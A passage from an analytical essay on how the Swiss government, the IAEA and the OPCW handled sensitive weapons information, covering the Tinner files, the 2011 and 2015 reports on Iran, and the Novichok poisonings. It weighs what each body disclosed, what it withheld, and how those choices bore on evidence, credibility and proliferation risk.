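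The IAEA's reports do not specify who could read the sealed documents. Nuclear weapons experts on the agency's staff had visited Libya, and the agency evidently kept some access to the documents, because in May 2004 it was still waiting for the results of forensic analysis. Four years later it reported that examining the documents, interviewing Libyan officials and network members, and getting information from Pakistan had revealed where most of the sensitive content probably came from and how it reached Libya. Some of that work would have been impossible if the IAEA had burned the documents in January 2004.

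Sealing Libya's copy did not secure any copies held by others. The IAEA had already acknowledged that it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove Libya's claim to have had no other copies. It later found that members of the network held a substantial amount of information on making a weapon, some of it more recent than a related document found in Iran. It also found that much of the network's sensitive material was electronic and therefore easy to copy.

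### The decision to destroy the Tinner files

Switzerland was one of the 13 countries from which the network had supplied Libya. In 2004 Swiss federal prosecutors began investigating the engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Marco and Urs. According to Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed*, prosecutors suspected them of helping to supply parts for Libya's programme. Crail reported in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that the files authorities seized included digital copies of an advanced weapon design, probably Pakistani.

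*Fall Tinner* (2009) is the fullest official account. It was written by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation (GPDel), the small parliamentary body that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services. According to the report, the justice ministry learned in July 2006 that the files seized from the Tinner family contained plans for nuclear weapons. On 14 November 2007 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, used its emergency powers to order the destruction of everything seized. The order included ordinary business papers because nobody had separated out the dangerous documents in time. The IAEA did a first sorting in December, but the government still destroyed the harmless papers.

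Press reports in May 2008 dated the destruction to December 2007. The GPDel's account dates it to February 2008, the same month the ministry first told the delegation about the decision. The delegation had not understood that all the files were about to be destroyed, and its recommendation to destroy only the weapon plans came too late.

Swiss President Pascal Couchepin confirmed the destruction on 23 May 2008. Expatica (2008) reported that he read out a statement, took no questions and said that the IAEA had observed the destruction. He said the documents were destroyed because the NPT did not allow Switzerland to keep them and because they might fall into the hands of terrorists or of a state not entitled to them.

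The legal reason was only partly right. When the Swiss government finally asked the IAEA about it in 2009, the agency replied that a state without nuclear weapons should in principle not possess such documents, but that it mattered how and why the state had obtained them. It said Switzerland should restrict access to people who strictly needed it, and that destroying the documents would be the safest course once they had served their purpose. The GPDel had reached much the same view in January 2009, that the treaty allowed Switzerland to use the plans as evidence in a criminal case but not to keep them permanently.

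The GPDel found no sign that there was a concrete security threat in November 2007. By then, the justice ministry had known about the plans for 16 months, and the government could still have protected them better. The Federal Council had assessed the risk without help from Switzerland's intelligence services. The GPDel concluded that destroying all the files was disproportionate.

Many suspected another motive for the destruction. The Swiss political chronicler Hirter records allegations that members of the Tinner family had worked with the CIA, and that the CIA wanted the files destroyed to protect its informants. The GPDel did find American pressure, but the United States had suggested giving the weapon plans to a state entitled to hold them, with continued access for Swiss prosecutors. The Federal Council never considered this offer. The offer doesn't show what else the United States may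 have wanted. But because the government destroyed the weapon plans together with everything else, it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether it was preventing proliferation or covering something up.

### The copies that survived

On 16 December 2008 a prosecutor found another set of the files in the federal prosecutors' own archive, according to *Jahresbericht 2009* (Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen und Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, 2010), the annual report of the parliamentary oversight bodies. The police had made the set in 2006, and everyone had forgotten it. It consisted of a police report and 39 binders, some of which contained weapon plans.

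This time the government sorted the papers first. In March 2009 an IAEA expert marked the weapon plans and the documents on uranium enrichment, and in May the prosecutors passed 24 of the 39 binders to the federal investigating magistrate, who was preparing the case. The Federal Council had hoped the IAEA would take the weapon plans and arrange for Swiss courts to have access to them. The IAEA had hinted as early as 2006 that this was not its job, and in June 2009 it refused.

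On 24 June the Federal Council decided to remove 103 pages of weapon plans, put placeholders in the binders and destroy the originals. Each placeholder would describe the nature of the missing page in roughly functional terms. The government would keep the enrichment papers until the case was over. Judges, prosecutors, the accused and their lawyers could read these papers and take notes by hand, but not copy them.

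The justice ministry defended the decision by quoting the IAEA's view that destruction was the safest way to keep the plans out of the wrong hands. The ministry left out the IAEA's condition that the plans should first have served their purpose. The criminal case was still open, so the IAEA's full advice supported keeping the plans a while longer under tight control.

The Federal Criminal Court objected the same day. It wanted the plans preserved until the end of the proceedings because the placeholders might not be enough for a fair trial. The objection seems right on evidentiary grounds. A placeholder contains only an official's view of what was on a page, and a defendant who disputes that view has nothing to show his own expert.

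Placeholders are still much better than the unmarked gaps that confused elected members of the Security Council in 2002. But those members only had to assess a declaration, whereas a criminal court may have to decide whether a particular page was part of a bomb design.

The Federal Council refused to reconsider. On 2 July the GPDel received a correction to the June decision that added a binder about the Tinners' cooperation with American intelligence to the material for destruction. Under a second correction, the government would withhold that binder from the prosecution but not destroy it. The binder was about intelligence, so it was poorly suited to a decision about weapon plans.

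*Fall Tinner* (2009), a press release from the justice ministry (EJPD) dated 10 July, repeated that the government would destroy the weapon plans. The government may later have changed this plan. According to TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*, the Federal Council put off destroying the copies until the courts had issued final judgments, which the Federal Criminal Court reported in February 2013. TagesWoche counts 58 pages of weapon information among those copies, not 103, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

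### The effect on the prosecution

The Federal Council had expected the destruction of the files to end the case, but prosecutors went ahead, and the magistrate opened his investigation in March 2008. When he asked the federal police to help him find copies of the destroyed papers, their director forbade them to help, and the Federal Council backed the ban. The GPDel thought the magistrate had a legal right to that help.

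The case reached final judgments, but this is weak evidence that the destruction was harmless. The 24 binders that the magistrate received in May 2009 existed only because the government had failed to carry out its own order. Nobody can say how much the destroyed originals would have added.

### Destroying or sealing

The case for destroying a copy is that it can then never leak. A sealed copy needs reliable guards for as long as the design is dangerous, which could be decades. The forgotten binders give this argument some support, because Swiss officials had lost track of bomb plans in their own building for more than two years.

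However, the same episode shows that destruction also depends on good record-keeping. The officials who ordered every copy destroyed missed that set and others that had reached the courts through appeals. Destroying the Swiss copies also could not eliminate the design if other members of the network had it. The benefit of destroying one copy therefore depends on how many others exist, which the government could not know.

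The argument against destroying a document is that nobody can then check claims about it. A defendant might say the drawings were harmless, or an inspector who finds a similar design in another country might want to compare the two. The IAEA had seen the Tinner plans and could say what they were, but others would have to rely on its account.

Switzerland had several alternatives:

- It could have kept the plans in secure storage and let judges and cleared experts read them there. The GPDel heard an outside expert and concluded that Swiss criminal procedure already provided the means to do this. It added that a sovereign state ought to be able to guard fewer than a hundred pages.
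- It could have accepted the American suggestion and given the plans to a nuclear-weapon state, with access for Swiss prosecutors. Libya's documents had gone to the United States in a similar way. In 2009 the Federal Council rejected this option partly on grounds of sovereignty. A Swiss court might also have worried about American custody, given the allegations about the CIA.
- It could have destroyed only the weapon plans in 2008 and kept everything else. The court would still have lost the plans, but not the rest of the evidence.

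The IAEA would not take custody of the plans. Sealing a package held by a state, as in Libya's case, requires less of the agency because the state stores and guards the package.

The best of these options for the trial was probably to store the designs securely until the judgments were final and then destroy them. That matches the IAEA's advice and, if TagesWoche is right, is close to what Switzerland eventually did with the surviving copies. An inspectorate would find it harder to choose a date for destruction, because its work doesn't end with a judgment as a criminal case does. In 2008 the IAEA was still investigating the Khan network, more than four years after the Board had found Libya in breach.

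## The IAEA's 2011 annex on weapons-related work in Iran

Because Libya had confessed, the IAEA could report that the country had held weapon documents without describing their contents. Iran denied ever having worked on a bomb, and the IAEA would have to describe the work to persuade governments otherwise. Its officials disagreed for some time about whether to do so.

### The unpublished summary

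By 2009 the IAEA had a large file of evidence that Iran had studied how to build a nuclear warhead. Much of it came from foreign intelligence services. Agency experts had written a summary, which was still unpublished. According to the Luxembourg Forum's *U.N. Nuclear Watchdog Denies Hiding Iran Information*, Western powers urged the agency to release the summary, hoping it would win Russian and Chinese support for more sanctions.

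France complained publicly. Philp (2009), in *France Claims ElBaradei Left Out Evidence of Iran Bomb*, reported that French officials had attended a technical briefing on the evidence and were surprised to find it missing from the agency's next report. Siasat's *France echoes Israeli claims against IAEA* quotes Foreign Minister Bernard Kouchner asking about ElBaradei, "Why doesn't he provide us with the annexes of his report?"

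ElBaradei (2009), in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, called such allegations "politically motivated and totally baseless". He said the Board had received all the relevant information that the agency had critically assessed under its standard practices. This denial doesn't cover a draft that had not finished that assessment, so the agency could have had a long written summary it hadn't shared with the Board, and ElBaradei's statement would still have been true.

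George Jahn of the Associated Press, in *Nuclear agency says Iran can make bomb*, then described a confidential document that appeared to be the summary. The IAEA's *Recent Media Report on Iran* (2009), issued that month in response to a media report, said the agency had "no concrete proof" of a past or present nuclear weapon programme in Iran. In October the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published extracts in *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009). The group described the 67-page text as a working document by an unknown author. One of the text's bold conclusions was that Iran had enough information to design and build a workable bomb.

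Agency staff did not all trust the evidence. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Safeguards v. EXPO* (2009) quotes the journalist Mark Hibbs's reporting on a quarrel between the agency's safeguards and diplomatic departments. The diplomats worried that the documents might be fakes, as Iran claimed. They had reason to be careful, because in 2003 the IAEA had found that evidence of renewed nuclear weapons work in Iraq was fabricated. Hibbs's sources suggested that the quarrel had kept the allegations out of the September report. Outside the agency, Porter (2009) argued in *Leaked Iran Paper Based on Intel that Split IAEA* that the leaked extracts rested almost entirely on the disputed documents and showed suspicions rather than real evidence.

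A diplomat quoted by the Luxembourg Forum said ElBaradei was also reluctant to publish material that could serve political ends and make the agency look biased. None of these accounts mentions fear of spreading weapons know-how. In 2009, at least, the reported reasons for withholding the summary were doubts about its evidence and worries about how governments would use it.

### Amano's decision to publish

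Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, succeeded ElBaradei at the end of 2009. According to the IAEA, he told the Board in September 2011 that he hoped to explain the agency's concerns about Iran more fully soon. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's Iran Report* (2011) notes that China and Russia pressed him to limit the detail, but it doesn't give their reasons. Amano went ahead with the fuller explanation, and he defended himself in a United Nations recording from November by asking, "Can I sit on this information?"

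The case against Iran appeared as an annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011), dated 8 November and marked "for official use only". The Board lifted the restriction on 18 November, but this made little practical difference because the press already had the text and the Arms Control Association had published its assessment on the day of the report. Anyone drafting such a document for 35 governments probably has to assume that the public will read it.

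### History and sources

The annex has three parts. The first recounts the history of the inquiry from 2002, including Iran's failures to report nuclear material, its 2003 promise of full disclosure, its later admissions, and the end of substantive cooperation on the weapons questions in August 2008. This part contains hardly any technical detail. It is meant to persuade by showing that Iran repeatedly acknowledged parts of its programme only after others had exposed them.

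The second part explains why the IAEA believed its evidence. The core of the evidence was a collection the agency called the "alleged studies documentation", more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings that had come to its attention in 2005. The IAEA had met several times with the member state that provided the collection, asked what forensic checks that state had made and pressed for more information about the underlying sources.

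More than ten member states had supplied further information, including financial records, details of purchases and travel, and health and safety documents. The agency also used satellite images, open publications, Iran's own statements, and interviews, including one with a leading figure in the Khan network. It judged this information to be "overall, credible" because the sources were consistent in their technical content, the people and organisations involved, and the dates.

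The number of states is a little misleading because their information supports the file as a whole, not each claim in it. For the alleged work on a neutron source, which helps start the nuclear chain reaction, the annex attributes most individual claims to a single state. The agency called its sources independent but didn't name the states, so outsiders cannot tell whether several were passing on the same intelligence.

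### How the indicator sections work

The third part has twelve sections on indicators, the IAEA's term for signs that a state is developing a nuclear explosive. The sections range from the programme's management and purchasing to uranium metal, explosives, computer modelling, test preparations and fitting a warhead to a missile. The agency assumed that the weapon was an implosion device, in which conventional explosives compress a nuclear core.

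Most of the technical sections follow a similar pattern. The IAEA explains what a component or activity is for, what Iran is said to have done, and who reported it. It then considers whether there could be an innocent use and asks Iran for an explanation.

| Section | Purpose | Allegation | Evidence | Innocent use | Request to Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detonators | To fire the explosives safely and quickly | Iran developed a fast, safe type in 2002–2003 | The alleged studies documents, Iran's own statements, papers by Iranian researchers | Exists, but rare | To explain why it needed them |
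| Explosive experiments | To check whether a design works, using substitutes for nuclear material | Iran made mock components and installed a test chamber at the Parchin military site | Member states, satellite images, a foreign expert's publication | None named | To explain the rationale |
| Computer modelling | To predict how a bomb's core would behave | Iran modelled such a core in 2008 and 2009 | Two member states | Unclear to the agency for the core studies, common for some related research | To engage and explain |

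The descriptions of purpose are functional descriptions. The annex includes them because, as Carlson explained, signs of weapons-related work persuade only readers who know what the signs mean. A diplomat who has never heard of a particular detonator can learn from the annex why it matters, but not how to make one.

The sections vary a good deal in strength. Iran had told the agency in 2008 that it had developed the detonators, so the only dispute was about their purpose, and the IAEA acknowledged that they had other uses. It was concerned partly because they could be combined with the system described in the next section, which would use many of them, or something similar, to start an implosion. The agency could see no purpose for modelling a core except a nuclear explosive, but its evidence of the modelling came from two unnamed governments, and Iran had confirmed none of it.

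The annex makes no compliance finding. Many of its sections end with a concern or a request for clarification, and the main report asks Iran to explain itself without declaring a breach. The IAEA therefore needed only enough detail to show that its questions were reasonable, which takes less than proving that Iran had built something.

### Figures, materials and people

In places the annex is more specific than its argument requires. It gives a performance figure that Iran supplied in 2008 for its detonators, and a limit on the quantity of explosive that the chamber at Parchin could contain. Another developer could learn from the detonator figure what Iran claimed to have achieved, but not how. The explosive limit is useful evidence that the chamber was big enough for the alleged experiments, though it also gives an imitator a rough idea of scale. The IAEA could have made the same point by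 writing "large enough for these experiments", but specialists could not then have compared the figure with what they knew of such chambers.

It is harder to see why the annex names the substitute materials that Iran allegedly used in two kinds of work. The agency's point was that a substitute can prevent contamination of a workplace or site. To follow that point, readers needed to know that Iran had used a substitute, but not which one. A material's name is far from a full recipe, but an editor could have removed it almost without weakening the case.

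Iran allegedly had access to a specific concept for setting off an explosive charge evenly. The annex's most significant disclosure is its confirmation, attributed to states with nuclear weapons, that some known nuclear devices used this concept. This is strong evidence against Iran, because a forger is much less likely to have invented the design and the idea is much less likely to have been a harmless curiosity. Anyone who already has a description of the concept also learns from the annex that experts consider it a proven route.

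The annex limits the damage by not naming the country that the concept came from, although the agency had confirmed which it was, and by describing the concept only by its function. A reader with no prior knowledge learns that such systems exist and what they are for. The confirmation would mainly help someone who had obtained the design elsewhere and doubted it. A customer of a smuggling network might well be in that position, so the risk isn't trivial.

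The IAEA also withheld the name of a foreign expert who it believed had assisted Iran, but gave his speciality, the approximate years he spent in Iran and the official reason for his stay. It also said that he had worked for much of his career in a nuclear weapon programme. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Lays Out Iran Weapons Suspicions*, the Washington Post identified him on 10 November, two days after the date of the IAEA's report.

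Identifying him affected more than his reputation. According to the annex, one of his publications had helped the agency confirm features of the chamber at Parchin. Readers who learned his name could then look for his papers, knowing that at least one was relevant. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard, because the information was already public and the IAEA had only drawn attention to it.

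### What is missing from the annex

The annex contains no weapon drawings and no measurements of the alleged warhead. It does not state whether the IAEA removed them to prevent proliferation.

In some passages, the agency evidently knew more than it printed. It had seen the results of the modelling calculations but gives none of them. It also says that the dimensions of the explosive system matched those of the payload that Iranian engineers were allegedly trying to fit into a missile, but it prints neither set of dimensions. This is a good way to use sensitive data as evidence. Readers learn that two figures from different parts of the file agree, which is what matters for the argument, but they have to trust the agency's comparison.

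The IAEA may have made such omissions to prevent proliferation, to protect intelligence sources, or simply to keep the document short. Governments that supplied the material had also set limits on its use. In September 2009 ElBaradei had called on them to let the agency share as much as possible with Iran, which suggests that they had restricted what the agency could show even to Iran.

In December 2002 the IAEA told the Security Council which classes of material it had cut from Iraq's declaration. A similar notice in 2011 would have taken one paragraph and revealed nothing dangerous. Because the annex has no such notice, its vague sentences are as hard to interpret as those in UNMOVIC's summary.

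Some omissions are political. Hibbs (2011), in *Atomic Dreams*, pointed out that the report does not identify who ordered the work or name any of Iran's leaders. It also gives no estimate of how close Iran was to a bomb. Hibbs thought such an estimate was outside the agency's job and probably beyond its knowledge. The report also omits the leaked draft's judgement that Iran had enough information to build a workable device. Whatever the motive, this omission had the same non-proliferation benefit as the agency's silence about the quality of Libya's documents.

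### Ruling out other payloads

The annex's most concise argument is a table on its last page. According to the alleged studies documents, Iranian engineers had redesigned the nose of the Shahab 3 missile to carry a new payload. The agency wanted to know what the payload was, but showing that it was a nuclear warhead by describing one would have meant publishing something close to a design.

The table lists six payloads that the missile might have carried: a biological weapon, a chemical weapon, ordinary high explosive, an electromagnetic pulse device, a satellite and a nuclear weapon. It rates each against features of the alleged project, such as its size and weight, the use of several detonators, the planned height of the explosion and a sketch of a test in a deep shaft. The possible ratings run from "likely" to "impossible".

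The chamber had no way to release its contents and no antenna. A satellite would need both, because it has to leave the vehicle that carries it and communicate with the ground, and a chemical or biological agent has to be released to harm anyone. A reader who knows a little about satellites and chemical weapons can follow this reasoning without knowing anything about how to build a nuclear weapon.

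Experts from states that had not supplied the documents took part in the assessment, much as cleared reviewers would. They concluded that the IAEA could rule out any non-nuclear payload that might be expected to explode in the air, although the public heard this conclusion only through the agency. The IAEA reports that Iran agreed at a meeting in May 2008 that the information, if true, would amount to a programme to develop a nuclear weapon.

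The argument by elimination depends on a complete list of alternatives, and somebody might think of a seventh payload. It also depends heavily on the evidence about the firing system that would make the payload explode. In the previous section, which covers only fitting the payload into the missile, the agency accepts that the engineering work could have been relevant to a non-nuclear payload. Most importantly, the table assumes that the documents are genuine, and Iran's concession did not help settle whether they are.

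### Iran's objections

In May 2008, three years before the annex, Iran answered most of the evidence in a 117-page assessment it gave the IAEA. Iran confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but dismissed the allegations as based on forged documents and fabricated data. It argued that electronic files are easy to manipulate and called the material on the firing system "an animation game". The IAEA complained that the assessment concentrated on faults of form and format.

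When the annex appeared, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the report "unbalanced, unprofessional and politically motivated", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Report says Iran nuclear weapons work continued til 2009*. Iran also wrote a formal explanatory note dated 18 November, which the IAEA circulated to members at Iran's request under a cover note, *Communication dated 8 December 2011 received from the Permanent Mission* (2011).

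The forgery claim deserves a serious answer, given what had happened over Iraq. The IAEA replied in the annex that the documents were too numerous, complex and comprehensive for forgery to be likely. In 2009 an intelligence official had told the Institute for Science and International Security that so much experimental data would be extremely hard to fake. The argument is plausible, but only someone who has read the thousand pages can test it. Publishing a few more technical details would not have helped readers much, because a competent forger would have got those right too.

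### More confirmation than revelation

Many specialists thought the annex contained little news. Thielmann (2011) subtitled his brief *The IAEA's November Report on Iran* "More Confirmation Than Revelation", though he also called the report a milestone in the agency's willingness to give the public detailed information. The physicist Christopher Hobbs wrote that the report mostly compiled and confirmed what other sources had already presented, but he found its detail unprecedented because earlier reports had made the case more abstractly.

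They were discussing confirmation of facts about Iran, such as the American intelligence finding that an organised weapons programme had stopped in 2003, not confirmation that a technical approach works. But the phrase should not reassure an editor worried about proliferation. Before November 2011, readers of the leaked extracts had a draft of unknown authorship that the agency had not endorsed. The Director General then endorsed much of the same account.

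Hobbs, Hibbs and the Arms Control Association all assessed what the annex showed about Iran, but none of them discussed whether it could help another state build a weapon. Its contents probably offered very little to a beginner. They were most likely to help people who already had designs or documents and wanted to know which to trust.

The hedges tended to disappear in accounts that reached ordinary readers. Amano worded his statement to the Board carefully, saying that the information pointed to work "relevant to" developing a nuclear explosive. The United Nations summary accompanying the recording of his statement turned this into credible information that Iran "is developing a nuclear weapon". Hobbs noted that much of the press likewise took the report as confirmation that Iran was intent on a bomb and close to getting one, which the IAEA had not said.

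### The final assessment of 2015

Iran resumed talks with the agency, and in July 2015 the two agreed on a plan to settle the outstanding questions by the end of the year. This led to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), which covers the same twelve subjects as the annex, in the same order. It contains less about how a weapon works and more about what the agency asked, what Iran answered and whether the answer was credible.

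The 2015 report gives less technical detail than the annex in some places. It omits the statement that known weapons use the initiation concept, and it replaces the name of one substitute material with a general phrase. But it repeats the name of the other material and the figure for the chamber's capacity. The agency doesn't appear to have followed a firm rule in its editing, and the report doesn't state one.

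The report also contains a new sort of disclosure, a negative confirmation. The IAEA judged that a process allegedly intended to supply uranium for the programme was technically flawed and of low quality compared with what Iran already had. Including this judgement was fair to Iran because it made the alleged effort look less advanced. But anyone who has the same process description can also learn from it not to waste time on that process, although the IAEA doesn't identify the flaw.

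The 2015 report's best refutations of Iran's explanations required no weapons knowledge. Iran said it had developed the detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and it listed five such accidents. The agency found that these did not fit the period and were unrelated to the detonator programme. Iran later listed six more, at least one of which did not appear to involve a detonator.

Parchin is a similar case. Iran said that the building that had supposedly housed the test chamber had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The IAEA analysed samples collected there in September 2015 and did not detect the compounds that would have indicated long-term storage. New satellite images supported earlier signs that a large cylinder had stood on the site in 2000. The chamber was gone, and the IAEA complained that extensive building work since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability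 to verify anything.

Carlson's account implied that ruling out an innocent explanation tends to require technical specifics. These two examples suggest that this is often true when the question is what a device could be for in general, but less so once the accused state has offered a particular explanation. Inspectors can check the dates, places and chemicals in that explanation and publish the result. This depends largely on the state being willing to give one. On its high explosives modelling work, Iran said in 2015 that the subject was military and that it couldn't discuss it.

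The IAEA concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive, and that later activities were not part of a coordinated effort. It stated that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device, both before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but called the calculations incomplete and fragmented. It also judged one sign of neutron source work to be weaker than it had previously thought. It had learned nothing new since 2011 about several subjects, including preparations for a test.

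### Whether the detail persuaded doubters

Ten days after the date of the 2011 report, the Board adopted a resolution expressing "deep and increasing concern" about Iran's programme. According to Arms Control Today, 32 members voted for it, Cuba and Ecuador voted against and Indonesia abstained. Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, which had all abstained on a 2009 resolution criticising Iran, voted in favour, apparently because the evidence had persuaded them.

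But the two resolutions were different. The 2011 text did not directly censure Iran, as some earlier ones had, and did not find it in non-compliance. Western governments had wanted something stronger, but China and Russia had objected. The final draft came from all five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany, which made it easier for others to support. The three states may have found the annex convincing or the resolution mild, and the vote alone is not enough to tell which.

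China and Russia are a more useful test, because Western powers had wanted the evidence published partly to persuade them. Both countries had the full annex and accepted an expression of concern, but still resisted a harsher text. They may have believed the evidence and opposed punishing Iran for other reasons, which more technical detail would not have changed.

The annex's potential effect was also limited by law, because safeguards agreements deal mainly with nuclear material. Much of the alleged work, such as testing detonators or fitting a payload into a missile, did not require any. In 2008 the agency had reported that it had not detected the use of nuclear material in connection with the alleged studies. The Board could therefore accept that every experiment in the annex took place and still lack the most straightforward ground for finding a breach.

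The Board based both of its formal non-compliance findings against Iran on other evidence. The 2005 finding followed Iran's failure to declare certain nuclear activities. In May 2025, the month before the second finding, the IAEA reported again on several sites, including Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, which the 2011 annex had already named. The agency concluded that three of the sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material.

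The 2025 finding dealt with a subject close to the annex's, but it rested mostly on Iran's failure to cooperate, so the Board didn't need to establish that a detonator was meant for a bomb.

The narrower ground did not produce a unanimous vote either. The Board's follow-up resolution of June 2026 passed with much less support than the 2011 text, though supporting it required governments to go further in condemning Iran. Across these votes, support seems to have depended more on what the Board asked members to endorse than on how much they had been told about the weapon.

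## The OPCW's Novichok reports and the later public listing of the chemicals

The IAEA set out its case on Iran in a single text that both governments and the public read. In 2018 the OPCW instead issued its reports on a nerve agent in two versions, a short summary for the public and a full version for governments. The summaries withheld the chemical's name and structure. Less than two years later, the same governments published a description of the family of chemicals it belonged to.

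### Testing the samples

On 4 March 2018 someone used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer whom Russia had convicted of espionage. The agent also injured his daughter and a police officer. According to McLeish's *The Skripal case*, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament eight days later that the agent was a Novichok, one of a series the Soviet Union had apparently developed in secret, and that Russia was very likely responsible. Russia denied it. Britain then accepted the OPCW's offer to examine the evidence.

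According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), its team checked the three patients' identities against official photographs and took blood from each. It also collected environmental samples at places in the city that might still be contaminated. The team asked for portions of the samples British officials had already taken, so that it could check the British analysis against its own. It sent all the samples to the OPCW's laboratory, which passed them on to designated laboratories (outside institutions the OPCW has approved for this work).

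The British ambassador to the OPCW gave more detail in Wilson (2018), *OPCW Executive Council meeting*. The team had used only its own equipment. Two laboratories tested the environmental samples, another two tested the blood, and all four found the nerve agent. The OPCW had also prepared a control sample containing an unrelated chemical, and the laboratories that received it reported finding that chemical.

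A record of who held each sample makes tampering harder. A control sample tests whether a laboratory reports what is in the tube or what it expects to find. The same mistake is less likely at two laboratories than at one. Readers can understand these precautions without knowing what the chemical was, so the process could give the result some credibility while the name stayed secret. Describing the process does not help anyone make a nerve agent.

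In its public summary, dated 12 April and about a page and a half long, the OPCW stated that its results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and that the chemical had almost no impurities. The name and structure were in the classified report, which any state party (a government that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention) could read. May had told Parliament only which group the agent belonged to, so the public did not know exactly which chemical Britain and the OPCW had identified.

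The statement about purity was useful to Britain. Wilson argued that it pointed to a highly sophisticated laboratory. An imitator learns from it that the agent was well made, but not how to make it.

A second poisoning followed at the end of June in the nearby town of Amesbury, where Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley fell ill after Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle. She died in July. The OPCW returned and sampled the contents of a small bottle that police had seized from Rowley's house. In its second *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), published in September, the OPCW reported that the chemical was the same one as in Salisbury and gave its concentration in the bottle as a percentage. It also reported that the laboratories had identified some impurities, but sensibly did not name them, since impurities can hint at how a chemical was made.

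The OPCW added that it could not tell whether the two attacks had used the same batch, because nobody knew how the bottle had been stored and the Salisbury samples had been exposed to moisture. Britain had invited the inspectors and would presumably have welcomed a match. Their refusal to go beyond the evidence gives readers a little more reason to trust them.

### What the reports did not decide

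Both summaries cite the treaty's provision on technical assistance, under which a government can ask the OPCW for expert help. The OPCW identified a chemical and established who had come into contact with it. Neither summary is a compliance finding, and the OPCW did not mention Russia or say that any government had broken the treaty.

Wilson acknowledged to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body, that neither the British laboratory nor the OPCW had identified the country or laboratory that the agent came from. Britain's case against Russia rested on other grounds, including intelligence about a Russian programme, earlier assassinations and Skripal's past.

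The treaty has separate procedures for suspected breaches, which range from written questions to an inspection demanded by another government. Alexander Kelle, who worked at the OPCW until 2019, writes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that Britain raised the poisoning at the OPCW without invoking these procedures. Russia complained that Britain should have used them, and its ambassador claimed that the treaty didn't provide for the kind of assistance Britain was getting.

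The narrow task made it easier to withhold the chemical's name. Publishing it would not have shown who carried out the attack. Russia's ambassador to the United Nations made the same point in Nebenzia (2018), *Letter dated 19 April 2018 from the Permanent Representative*, arguing that any properly equipped laboratory could have made the substance.

Later accounts often attributed more to the OPCW than it had said. For example, Kimball wrote in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that the OPCW had confirmed the use of Novichok. This is a fair inference, since the OPCW had agreed with Britain about the substance's identity and Britain had called it Novichok. But Kelle points out that the OPCW itself called it only a toxic chemical.

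### What outsiders could check

Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, complained in the Security Council on 18 April that the summary did not even name the chemical, and that discussing the classified part in an open meeting would break the OPCW's confidentiality rules. He blamed Britain for both. Part of this complaint is reasonable, because Britain was accusing Russia in public and Russia could not lawfully use the full report to reply in public.

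Britain replied that it had asked the OPCW to circulate the full report "without any redaction or amendment". Every state party, including Russia, had received the same text as Britain. This was a much better arrangement than the one in 2002, when elected members of the Security Council had to judge Iraq from an edited declaration. But Britain's reply answers the objection only for governments, because everyone else had a summary that stated conclusions and outlined the procedure.

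The name may not have helped the public much, since a reader at home cannot test a blood sample, but an independent chemist could have used it to ask whether the reported facts were consistent with that chemical. Nebenzia raised such questions himself, asking how a substance that supposedly broke down in damp conditions could have turned up weeks later, and why some victims had taken hours to fall ill. Earlier that day, at the OPCW's Executive Council, Wilson had rejected a similar Russian claim about damp conditions, saying that the OPCW had found the chemical to be stable. The OPCW had left this property out of its summary, and it came out in the public argument instead.

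Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had already publicly named both the chemical and one of the laboratories on 14 April, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). He also claimed that the samples contained traces of a different agent, an incapacitating one that NATO countries had once held. The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the Executive Council that this was a misreading, because a chemical related to that agent had been in the control sample and had nothing to do with Salisbury.

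Üzümcü said that the full report covered the control sample, so governments could check his explanation, but the public had to decide whether to believe him or Lavrov. The laboratory's contract with the OPCW barred it from commenting. The OPCW might have avoided some of the confusion by mentioning in its April summary that it had used a control sample, without saying what was in it.

Lavrov's statement also shows a general weakness of tiered reports. A single government with access to the full version can quote it selectively to an audience that cannot check it, and can also publish the confidential details. But his naming of the chemical was less useful to an imitator than the OPCW's would have been, because Russia was a party to the dispute and was misdescribing other parts of the same report.

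Governments had to take some things on trust too. Üzümcü said that the OPCW does not give states the laboratories' full reports, because these might reveal which laboratories did the work. McLeish records that Russia had asked for the names of the laboratories and the team leader, and that the OPCW refused. These refusals had nothing to do with preventing proliferation. Cleared outside experts could in principle have reviewed the laboratory data and reported on it, but the OPCW's summaries mention no such review.

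No fuller text would have satisfied Russia's main demand, which was for its own experts to take part in the investigation.

### Why governments listed the chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention's public Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no use except as weapons. When governments finished negotiating the treaty in the early 1990s, they left Novichoks out of the schedules. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) says that Western governments already knew about the agents but kept them out of the talks, partly to protect intelligence sources and partly because publicising a new class of nerve agent might help it spread.

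The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibited Novichoks as weapons even before any were listed in its schedules. Under the treaty's general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone intends to use it to harm people or animals.

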